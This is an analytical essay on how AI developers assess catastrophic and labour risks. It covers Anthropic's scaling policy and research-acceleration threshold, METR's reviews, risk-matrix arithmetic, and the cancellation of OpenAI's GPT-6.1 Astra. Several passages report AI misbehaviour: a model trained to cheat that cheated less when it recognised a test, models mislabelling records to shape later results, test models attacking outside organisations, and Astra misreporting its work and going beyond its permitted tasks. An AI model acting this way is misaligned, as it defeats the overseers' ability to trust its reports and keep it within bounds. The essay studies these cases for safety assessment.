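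In a hypothetical example, the chance of such misalignment is 2 per cent. If safeguards would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, the expected harm is 0.4 per cent of the worst case. If they would prevent only 20 per cent, because whatever hid the misalignment from the tests also hides it from the safeguards, the expected harm is 1.6 per cent, four times as high.

Anthropic's February account of the threat included innocent mistakes by AI in high-stakes settings. According to thezvi, the August chapter excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The narrower scope makes the argument easier to state, but an AI system that corrupts a safety experiment by accident can do as much damage as one that does so deliberately.

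Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These included attacks on three organisations by Claude models under test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the attacks to a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic thought its eight claims probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating out of caution. This was sensible, because a surprise in one part of the company's work is a reason to trust its other arguments less.

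In February Anthropic argued that the risk from biological weapons was very low, partly because filters blocked dangerous biological exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off on one set of systems from May 2025 to April 2026. Those systems served about 50,000 contractors who rate the models' answers, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. A later search of the exchanges found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic raised its risk rating for these weapons to low but not negligible, and acknowledged that other similar failures had become more likely. The February argument may have been logical, but it relied on a claim about the filters that nobody had checked.

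### Has Anthropic reached the research threshold?

In February 2026, before the policy took its present wording, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Models were also reaching top scores on the older research tests, so those tests no longer distinguished a good research assistant from a model that could replace the staff.

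Anthropic used a newer test, CoBench, to help judge whether its models could replace its researchers. The test measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the whole research staff would score about 85 per cent. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Even a score of 85 per cent would be indirect evidence, because diagnosing a known problem is different from deciding what to study.

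Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

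METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. The interval includes 2, so these scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

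Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People often misjudge their own productivity gains, and METR relied on informal polls and interviews. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why it matters that Anthropic measures progress rather than productivity.

In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Zinner points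 out that the two positions are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

Counting expected progress is wise because by the time test scores prove that research has accelerated, the research has already happened. Anthropic admits that it has recognised an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders need to see a forecast to examine it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

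Meeting the threshold calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plan. It does not oblige the company to stop, since Anthropic has dropped its earlier commitment to pause. One of the measures is an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological-weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this system in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule. For a company whose AI does much of its research, the most relevant measure is "eyes on everything", Anthropic's name for keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for problems.

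### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two levels for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

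The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also includes a more tentative approach to models that might use their reasoning to evade human control.

All three companies have a threshold for automated research, but they set it at different points.

| | Speed of progress | Replacement of researchers |
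|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the earlier rate, substantially through automation | All its research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of the cost |
| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | Five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months | An agent better than human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Substantially faster than in the past | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost |

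A company progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate would be just short of Anthropic's figure and less than halfway to OpenAI's. Whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI also has an earlier warning level, High, which a model reaches when it helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. An assessor who hears that a model is "below the threshold" should therefore ask which company's threshold is meant.

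The companies also set thresholds for different risks. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that its Astra model crosses the critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic has four thresholds but no separate one for cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the quantitative method described earlier, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

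Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, a description of the abilities at which it would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. SaferAI promotes numerical risk estimates, so its criteria penalise companies that rely on arguments in words. The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and predate Anthropic's rewritten policy. Still, nobody can show that a company has exceeded its limit on acceptable risk if its framework doesn't state one.

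### Where the method can fail

Developers can change the thresholds they set for themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and act independently into a checkpoint, because it decided that the abilities it had in mind did not require stronger safeguards. It revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the cutoff date for the model assessments in its August report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) concludes that a policy its authors can rewrite at any time depends mainly on trust.

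Companies can have honest reasons for revising a threshold. The early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and keeping a bad one could waste effort on a harmless ability. Anthropic's November announcement also counts in the company's favour, since a company determined to avoid its own threshold could have waited for more data. Its motives may have been mixed, though, because a warning in a share filing gives the company legal protection and is also a sign to investors that its research is speeding up. thezvi reasonably suggests that a company should need much stronger grounds to relax a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

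Tests may also understate what a model can do. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of single attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A company that tests only one attempt could therefore underestimate what a user who keeps trying can get the model to do.

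How large an improvement looks also depends on the test. Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's general index, but it beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench. An assessor who had only the general index would have called the improvement small.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In one Anthropic experiment, described by thezvi, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. When they presented a task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test called for restraint. The same wording made little difference to the version without this training. The experiment shows that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other situations, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August argument. It does not show how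 common the problem is, because the researchers created it deliberately.

AI also increasingly helps to produce the evidence. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the August chapter on misalignment before publication, with access to many internal discussions and documents. Clubic reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude judged the chapter broadly honest but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. An internal reviewer that can read so much so quickly and find fault is useful, but Mythos 5 was one of the models the chapter assessed, so its approval cannot count as independent evidence.

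This danger has appeared in simulations, where Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that leading models sometimes mislabelled records in ways that would shape later results. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, key evidence may be suspect, and it recommends very high standards of proof. Some of that proof has to come from people or from simpler tools that the assessed model has not influenced. This becomes more expensive as the volume of evidence grows, which is why companies turned to AI for help.

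### The threshold applied to the accounting agent

The automated-research threshold concerns the agent's machine-learning experiments, not its bookkeeping. (The figures that follow are illustrative.)

Suppose the agent's maker employs 200 researchers and engineers at $300,000 each, or $60 million a year. Under the replacement test, the agent would reach the threshold if it could do all their work for up to $300 million. It cannot do all their work, because people still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

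The company can use its release dates for the speed test. If each version is an equal step forward, cutting the time between versions from twelve months to nine, as in the earlier example, makes progress 12 ÷ 9, or 1.33, times as fast. Doubling the speed would mean a new version every six months. But the company must also compare this with its best earlier period, and before it had the agent it once released three versions ten months apart. It would therefore reach the threshold when it released a new version every five months.

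The company must then forecast the next intervals. If it expects them to be seven months and then five, that amounts to a doubling, and under Anthropic's wording it would meet the threshold now. It would also have to show how much of the speed comes from the agent and how much from new staff or chips. It could run some projects without the agent and compare their progress, although managers will be reluctant to slow down a project just to measure this.

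This test would miss two dangers. One is that the company could sell the agent to ten larger AI laboratories and speed up their research far more than its own. The company's release dates would not show this, so it would have to ask those customers how they use the agent, or limit the agent's ability to run experiments for them.

The other is loss of oversight. In the earlier example, the safety team could review only a fifth of the agent's experiments after three new versions. That could happen well before progress doubles. Anthropic suggests that adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure may be worthwhile, with less demanding safeguards. The company in the example could decide now that if people review fewer than half of the experiments, the agent may not start new ones until the team catches up.

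The company's first safety argument can simply be that the agent cannot improve itself unaided, because people choose the experiments. This argument holds only while people actually make those choices. If managers start approving the agent's proposals without reading them, the company will be relying on its log monitor instead, and it should test how much the monitor misses before that happens.

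## Comparing unlike risks and deciding whether to proceed

The maker of the accounting agent could complete every assessment described so far and still not know whether to release it. The company would have an estimate of 180,000 lost bookkeeping jobs and an argument that the agent's experiments are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These results have different units and rest on very different evidence, but both affect the same decision because the company has one release date and one budget. Money spent on retraining bookkeepers cannot also be spent on reviewing experiments. A year's delay would give both the bookkeepers and the safety team more time, but clients would wait a year for cheaper accounts. Any choice the board makes implies a view of how the risks compare, even if nobody on the board states it.

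### Rating 24 risks on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts very different AI risks on a single scale. In a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards, and again assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and the table shows its top three levels for three of them.

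| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse |

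Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent. Inequality and unemployment was at 11 per cent, as was the centralisation of power. AI that pursues its own goals was at 9 per cent.

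The scale cannot support the conclusion that unemployment is likelier than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, although these figures imply it if taken literally. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples for each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

The anchors for deaths and money don't match either. US government agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, 1 million deaths come to $10 trillion, 100 times the scale's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. A $100 billion loss is described on the scale as "economic collapse", but it equals a year's pay for about 2.2 million people earning $45,000. An expert who went by the dollar figure might therefore find catastrophic job losses easier to imagine than one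 who went by the description. The top level also has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1 million people gets the same rating as one that kills everyone.

Different people also rated different risks. Only 66 of the experts claimed expertise in inequality and employment, compared with 125 in misaligned AI, and specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study. Each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" safeguards would be. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference line, not an objective threshold, and did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

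MIT's study summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks. But the frameworks the study cites are for dams, where everyone agrees on what a failure is.

Comparing the same risk with and without safeguards is more reliable, because the scale's flaws affect both figures. The experts thought safeguards would cut the risk from competition between developers from about 17 to 7 per cent, and the risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent. Many attributed the risks that stayed high to economic forces, such as the advantage of already owning powerful AI. Filtering a model's answers would not change those forces, so a company could get every technical safeguard right and still leave much of the economic risk in place.

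### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

Many organisations compare risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team places each risk in a box, and the box determines its priority. In a common version, the team numbers the bands on each side and multiplies each risk's two numbers.

Suppose the accounting company uses three bands for likelihood (below 1 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent, and above 10 per cent) and three for severity (below $1 billion, $1 billion to $100 billion, and above $100 billion). The table compares the resulting scores with expected losses (probability multiplied by damage). All figures are illustrative, and extinction is counted as the loss of 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each.

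| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms stop hiring trainees | 60% | $2 billion | 3 × 2 = 6 | $1.2 billion |
| An attacker uses the agent to shut down payment systems | 9% | $90 billion | 2 × 2 = 4 | $8.1 billion |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.1% | $80 quadrillion | 1 × 3 = 3 | $80 trillion |

The matrix ranks the three risks in the reverse order of their expected losses, partly because the team multiplies the band numbers. When each band covers values ten or more times larger than the last, the band numbers behave like logarithms, so the team should add them. But adding them still puts trainee hiring first, with scores of 5, 4 and 4, because the top severity band includes both a loss of $101 billion and the end of humanity.

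The team could add more severity bands until extinction had its own. The rank of extinction would then depend on whether its likelihood was 0.1 per cent or 0.0001 per cent, which the team cannot measure. A risk matrix is more useful for risks of a similar kind and size, such as different errors in clients' accounts.

### An unverifiable number decides the result

Expected losses avoid the problem of bands by using the figures themselves. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI causes job losses costing $100 billion and a 0.1 per cent chance that it kills all 8 billion people:

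Job losses: 0.3 × $100 billion = $30 billion

Extinction: 0.001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 trillion

The expected loss from extinction is more than 2,600 times as large. It would be the larger loss at any probability of extinction above $30 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion, or about 4 in 10 million.

The break-even probability stays low even if a life is valued at much less than $10 million. That figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks: if 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Nobody knows whether it makes sense to apply that price to everyone at once, and the $80 quadrillion total is several hundred times the world's yearly output. But a tenth of the price would raise the break-even probability only to about 4 in a million, and counting future generations would make it much lower.

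Even very sceptical forecasters give probabilities above the break-even point. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 1 in a million. But nobody can test whether the right figure is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million, and the smaller figure would reverse the ranking. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny chance of an enormous loss can always outweigh a near-certain smaller one. Anyone could use such a rule to stop any project by describing a large enough disaster.

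The company also needs to estimate how much releasing its agent would change the probability of extinction. If the release adds 1 in 10 million to that probability, the expected loss is $8 billion, slightly more than the $7.6 billion that dismissed bookkeepers might lose in a weak economy. If it adds 1 in a billion, the expected loss is $80 million. The agent could also reduce the risk if safety researchers used it well. The company therefore cannot be sure whether the release would raise or lower extinction risk, let alone by how much.

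### Deciding without a reliable probability

A regulator can avoid weighing the two harms against each other by setting the highest acceptable probability of a given harm and refusing any activity that exceeds it, however profitable. A company then can't use an economic benefit, such as cheaper bookkeeping, to justify a risk to everyone's life. But the limit has to cover all developers' combined risk. If 20 companies each run a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe every year for ten years, the total is about 1 in 5,000. Developers must also show that they are within the limit, which requires estimating a probability that can't be measured. In practice, AI companies set limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm.

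A precautionary rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the work is safe before going ahead if a harm is plausible and permanent. This suits extinction much better than job losses, most of which can be reversed at some cost. The usual objection is that delay also does harm, for instance to patients who would have benefited from a faster discovery. That objection is weak against pausing the accounting agent's experiments for six months, which would mainly reduce the company's lead, but stronger against a long halt to all AI research.

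A company can also assess each risk separately and require a project to pass a test for each, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Anthropic comes close to this by keeping its catastrophic-risk policy apart from its work on other social effects, though that work doesn't impose a comparable test. Separate tests prevent a speculative figure of $80 trillion from outweighing a well-supported estimate of lost jobs, but they don't show how to divide a budget among the risks.

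In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In a simple version of his model, AI raises people's consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it before stopping for good. According to the model, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times annual consumption.

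The answer then depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years. People who survive end up 55 times richer, but there is a 33 per cent chance that nobody does.
- If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 per cent.

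Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI makes lives longer, because the gain is then in years of life too. The calculation shows that two people can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about whether to proceed, because they value wealth differently. But the 1 per cent it uses is an assumption, like the 0.1 per cent above. The model also has only one typical consumer, so it cannot represent a bookkeeper who loses a job while everyone else gets richer.

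### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice has companies judge each systemic risk against its own criteria, without converting harms into a common unit. For each of the four specified risks, such as loss of control, a company that signs the Code defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't yet reached. For other systemic risks, the company may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain why its criteria lead to an acceptable level of risk.

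The company then has to apply these criteria with a safety margin, in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understate its abilities, or the safeguards fail or are bypassed.

Suppose the accounting company's higher tier starts at 60 per cent on a test of running experiments unaided, and its agent scores 50 per cent. Suppose also that earlier tests understated its agents' scores by up to 7 points, and that a planned update could add another 5. The agent could then reach 62 per cent, so the company should treat it as already in the higher tier.

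If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it. This makes the decision harder to fudge than a private judgement by the board, but the company still chooses its own tiers and decides what margin is appropriate. The Code also requires the overall systemic risk to be acceptable, but gives no method for combining different risks, such as loss of control and manipulation. Job losses enter the decision only if the company has classed them as a systemic risk.

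### Absolute and relative risk

Another dispute is about whether a company should consider absolute or relative risk. Absolute risk is the danger from the company's AI, given its safeguards. Relative risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk, is the difference the AI makes to the overall danger when other companies are building similar systems anyway.

For example, suppose that AI from all developers together carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one leading company paused, rivals would take over most of its work and the chance would fall to 4.8 per cent. That company's AI may be as dangerous as anyone's, but its relative contribution is only 0.2 percentage points. If the pause instead put a reckless rival in the lead, the total could rise above 5 per cent. (All these figures are illustrative.)

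Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep absolute risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. The footnote's later wording let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause.

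Anthropic gave three reasons besides its fear of letting less careful developers set the pace. First, its tests were inconclusive. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and increasingly favoured competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest level of protection against theft of a model by state hackers as "currently not possible".

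In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause that might badly damage the company. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted assessors to be able to report a high risk without triggering a consequence that nobody at the company thought wise. He also expects some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* made the same point, referring to competitors "blazing ahead".

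Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its automated-research threshold partly supports this argument. Under the old policy, a similar announcement could have forced Anthropic to stop, so it might have found more reasons to doubt that it had met the threshold. But critics also fear that companies will carry on after making such an announcement, as Anthropic did.

Many critics object to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one writer recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another says that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Another commenter points to the money that Anthropic's leaders stand to make when the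 company sells shares. That financial interest is a good reason for outsiders to check the leaders' argument, though it doesn't refute it.

thezvi counts a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those that Anthropic abandoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, claims in a remark quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* to have been right to call the policy empty. "Empty" goes too far. By Anthropic's account, the policy pushed it to build its filters against biological weapons, and Karnofsky doubts that it would have made them as robust otherwise.

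The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the dropped commitments to pause. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so although they agree that Anthropic deserves criticism, they probably disagree about what it should do instead.

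Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate its relative risk. They prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose, of dropping the promise openly and publishing more about its risks. But they also think that a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk will alarm the public less than a pause would have, and that Anthropic will largely be evaluating itself.

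Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy keeps part of the old promise in a weaker form. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The November announcement brings this promise closer to applying. Whether it applies depends on how Anthropic judges its rivals' progress, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to conclude that they are close behind.

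If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on relative risk to justify proceeding, it must also report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. This requirement is sensible because relative risk is relevant to whether a pause would help, but the public can't judge how much danger it faces without knowing the absolute risk.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can change a decision even without an agreed way to compare risks. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its AI model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

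NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also improved in one way. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. Persistence is valuable in an agent that works alone, but may be dangerous if the agent ignores the limits of its task. Jain described safety as involving a trade-off and said the model had not quite met OpenAI's standard. OpenAI therefore did not let the gain in persistence offset the failures in honesty and staying within scope, which is how separate tracks are supposed to work.

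Outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original report did not identify them. Comparing a model with its predecessor is convenient, but it measures only relative safety. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, a company can keep releasing models that carry a high absolute risk.

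Commercial interests probably also made this decision easier. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its models had broken into outside systems. The cancellation covered the release to users, so it doesn't show that the company would stop training a model or using it internally. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The case is good evidence that a leading company will give up a planned launch after bad test results, but much weaker evidence of what a company would do if a highly profitable and well-behaved model added slightly to the risk of extinction.

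### A decision for the accounting agent

The accounting company could split its product, since the two harms come from different skills. It could sell a version that only does accounts, and keep the experiments in-house for as long as people can review them. It would then largely avoid having to weigh bookkeepers' jobs against a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

Each part still needs its own decision. For the bookkeeping, the company can weigh clients' savings against workers' losses, using figures that improve with every trial. It should also consult people outside the company, because otherwise its board alone decides how much other people should lose. Experts in the Delphi study rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing them.

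The board can work out the probability of extinction at which it would change its mind about the experiments. Suppose they would earn the company $200 million a year. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, a year's profit would justify the risk only if that year's experiments added less than a 1 in 400 million chance of extinction. Nobody could show that the risk is that small. If the board goes ahead anyway, it is relying on a reason other than expected losses, such as a limit on what the agent may do or a belief that rivals would run the same experiments. It should record that reason so that it can reconsider if the agent exceeds the limit or the rivals stop.

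## Reducing the risks and checking the results

Suppose the accounting company splits its product, selling the bookkeeping agent and keeping the machine-learning experiments in-house. It then has to choose measures against each risk and check whether they work. It can take some measures alone, but others need its customers' cooperation, and the largest need a government, because no developer can levy taxes or pay unemployment benefits.

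### Which measures have to be ready first

No company can afford every safeguard before release, so it needs an order. Cost and likelihood matter, but reversibility should come first. A measure can wait until harm appears only if people can still act in time:

Time to notice + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

For example, hiring figures might take a year to show that firms have stopped taking on trainees, and paid placements might take another year to set up. If the accounting profession could recover from five missing years of trainees, the company can wait for the figures and spend its money where they show a problem. Someone who steals the agent's model weights, the numbers it learned in training, may need only a few hours. If the company takes three days to notice, nothing it does afterwards will get the copy back. It therefore has to protect the weights from the day it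 starts training. (These periods are illustrative.)

Some harm to workers is also hard to reverse. A bookkeeper who loses a job at 60 may never find another, so notice has to come before the dismissal. Wage insurance needs a law and an office to run it, so a government that waits for a recession will probably be too late.

### Protecting workers

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has written a job impact assessment that any company can use. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) sets out these steps:

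1. Go through 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk, and record which are present. Any likelihood above zero counts.
2. Record who would gain and who would lose, by skill, place and demographic group, and how this might change.
3. Repeat the exercise for suppliers, clients and competitors.
4. Work with the affected workers on a measure against every risk, starting with the most severe.

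Severity here includes "irremediability", meaning how hard it would be to restore people to their former position.

The accounting agent would show several signals of risk. It eliminates core tasks, which the guidelines treat as significant if those tasks make up more than 10 per cent of a job, weighted by importance. It reduces opportunities for apprenticeship. It may also make accountants' work more tiring by leaving them only the difficult cases. Cheaper accounts for clients would count as an opportunity, but the guidelines reject the idea of a "net benefit" because the people who gain are often not the people who lose.

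The guidelines suggest working out how much consumers gain for each job lost. In the running example, the agent saves $13.5 billion in labour a year and eliminates 180,000 jobs. If clients receive the whole saving, they gain $75,000 a year for each job. That is more than the $45,000 a bookkeeper earned, but under the guidelines the company still needs a plan for the bookkeepers.

The assessment is better at finding harms than at measuring them. Since any likelihood above zero counts, a versatile agent will show most of the 18 signals, and the company can't tell from a long list of ticks where to spend its money. Partnership on AI describes the tool as high-level and expects users to follow it with deeper analysis.

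The company that makes the agent can take three kinds of measure itself, the simplest of which is advance notice. Some American employers already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The company could require a longer period in its contracts, and apply it to small firms too.

Staged introduction can do more. If all 180,000 jobs in the example disappeared in one year, employers would have to dismiss at least 105,000 people, because only about 75,000 bookkeepers leave in a normal year. Over five years, normal departures could cover the whole cut. The maker could slow the change by limiting how many clients it takes on each quarter, though a rival may serve the ones it turns away. Slowing down also doesn't help trainees, because they lose an opening each time an employer doesn't replace someone who leaves.

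The maker also controls the agent's design. In research for the guidelines, frontline workers often welcomed AI that took over their side tasks but tended to be less satisfied when it automated their core tasks. The company could leave the agent's training mode on by default so trainees still get practice, though some client firms will switch it off.

### Evidence on retraining and wage insurance

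Companies that expect to displace workers often promise retraining, which has a mixed record in the United States. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a national programme between 1987 and 1992 that found no statistically significant gain in earnings or employment. Workers who lost jobs to foreign trade and joined a separate federal programme earned slightly less after four years than similar workers who did not join.

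A newer national trial tested training separately from other help. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) found that one-to-one help from staff was effective, but the evidence on training was inconclusive and suggested no benefit within 30 months. The trial was a weak test of training, because people offered it enrolled only slightly more often than people who were not. In an earlier report from the same project, D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015) estimated that intensive help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7 to 20 per cent. Money may therefore be better spent on an adviser who helps a bookkeeper look for work than on a course.

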